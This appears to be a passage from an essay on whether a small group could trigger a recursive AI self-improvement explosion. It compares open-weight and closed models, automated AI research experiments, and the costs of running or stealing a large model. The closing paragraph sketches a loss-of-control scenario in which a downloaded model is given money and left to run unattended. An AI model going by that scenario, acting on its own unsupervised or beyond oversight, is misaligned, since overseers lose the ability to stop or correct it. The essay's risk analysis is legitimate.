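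*How far behind are open models?* gives a reason to distrust the shortest estimates. It compares about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability.

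None of this shows that a small group could lead. The best open-weight models come from companies with large staffs and many chips, though fewer than OpenAI or Google. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, announced by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Moonshot got close to the leaders by building a larger model than its open-weight rivals had, which is not the path Goetz imagined for a small project.

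### Seven hundred experiments in two days

A small group can now do a surprising amount of AI research on very little hardware. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a program that runs on a single graphics card. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result is better, and then tries another change.

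Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, training became 11% faster. This pace of improvement is unlikely to last, because the agent finds the easy improvements first. If it did last, with another 11% gain every two days, efficiency would rise a millionfold in less than nine months.

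Kahn points out that this wasn't quite self-improvement, because the agent worked on a much smaller and simpler model than the one it ran on, and the training code was only 630 lines long. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to do this with swarms of agents, testing ideas on small models and trying the best ones on larger and larger models. He calls this "just engineering". It suits a large company, since the programmers with one graphics card can only test ideas on small models.

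Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* is a more careful test of what AI can do alone on one machine. Prime Intellect gave 18 AI models the same task across 153 runs. Each run used a computer with eight H200 cards (a newer version of the H100) and no internet access. The task was to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the best that people had managed was 2,600.

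| AI model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3,205 | 12.3% |

The best run lasted almost nine days. At $2 per card-hour, the cards would cost only about $3,300, not counting the fees for using Claude. A few programmers could afford to repeat the run, but they could not have built the AI that did the research. Kimi K3 did almost as well as Opus 5, so a group could get a fairly good AI researcher without an American company's permission.

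Most of the models had similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models gave up on a method after a single poor result, or took a bug in their code as proof that the idea was bad. Better ones repeated tests with doubtful results and later returned to ideas that had failed. This is some evidence that AI is learning to choose experiments well, a skill that matters most to projects with little hardware.

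But no run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled ones that researchers had already published. Prime Intellect also cautions that methods from this kind of contest may not work in larger models. A desktop AI a million times more efficient than a company's would need a fundamentally new method.

### A small company for self-improving AI

Some new companies have made self-improvement their main business. One of them, Recursive, was worth $4.65 billion by December 2026, according to *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about a three-hundredth of the valuation Anthropic was seeking, but far more than a few programmers with a desktop could hope for. Even a company that is small for this field starts with the sort of money Goetz had in mind.

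In 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported what the company's automated research system had achieved. One task, a version of Karpathy's, was to train the best small language model it could with a fixed amount of compute. The system reached the previous best result 1.3 times as fast. Another task was a race to train a small model to the same accuracy that Prime Intellect used, and the system cut the record time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

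These are real but small improvements on records that many skilled people had worked on. The second saves less than 3%. Recursive says it chose tasks with clear scores and little random variation because they suit automated research, so the results probably show the system at its best. The results put Recursive among the leaders on small models, but they are not evidence that it has a method the large companies lack.

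### Starting from somebody else's model

A small group could get its first AI without training one from scratch. It could download an open-weight model as capable as a human researcher, once one exists, or steal a company's best model. Either way, it would have a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, without paying for the training.

A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill the memory of 35 H100s at one byte per parameter. Renting these GPUs costs about $70 an hour, or $610,000 a year, which is too much for most hobbyists but easily affordable for a small company. A thief with access to a similar model could copy it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second in about two and a half days.

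Several of Goetz's premises still apply to this group. The first copy of its AI would use all the compute the group could afford, and the group could add machines without understanding how the model worked. If the AI needed 35 H100s, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would provide roughly 340,000 to 460,000 times that much compute. If the AI could earn money, it could pay for much of its own growth, as a desktop AI could.

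The premise that the large organisation's AI needs far more hardware is false. The company that trained the model runs it on the same 35 cards, so its AI has the same headroom, and the company already owns or rents many of the machines that the small group would have to find. If OpenAI used half of its end-of-2025 compute to improve such a model, the model would improve about 160 times as fast as it would for a group with 35 cards, under Ord's equation with λ at 0.5.

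The company also has a head start. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and even if the group steals a model, its owner had it first. The group may also lack the training data or the code, which would make the model harder to improve. It could still publish or sell small changes, but the company could easily copy them, whereas the AIs Yudkowsky discussed in 2008 could not easily copy changes from one another.

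The small group might still act differently from the company. A company worried about its AI can keep it on its own machines and stop work if something goes wrong. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it takes only one careless group to give a copy some money and let it run unattended. A small group could start an intelligence explosion this way without having built the first human-level AI, but only if every company with a similar model had held back from starting one in the months before.
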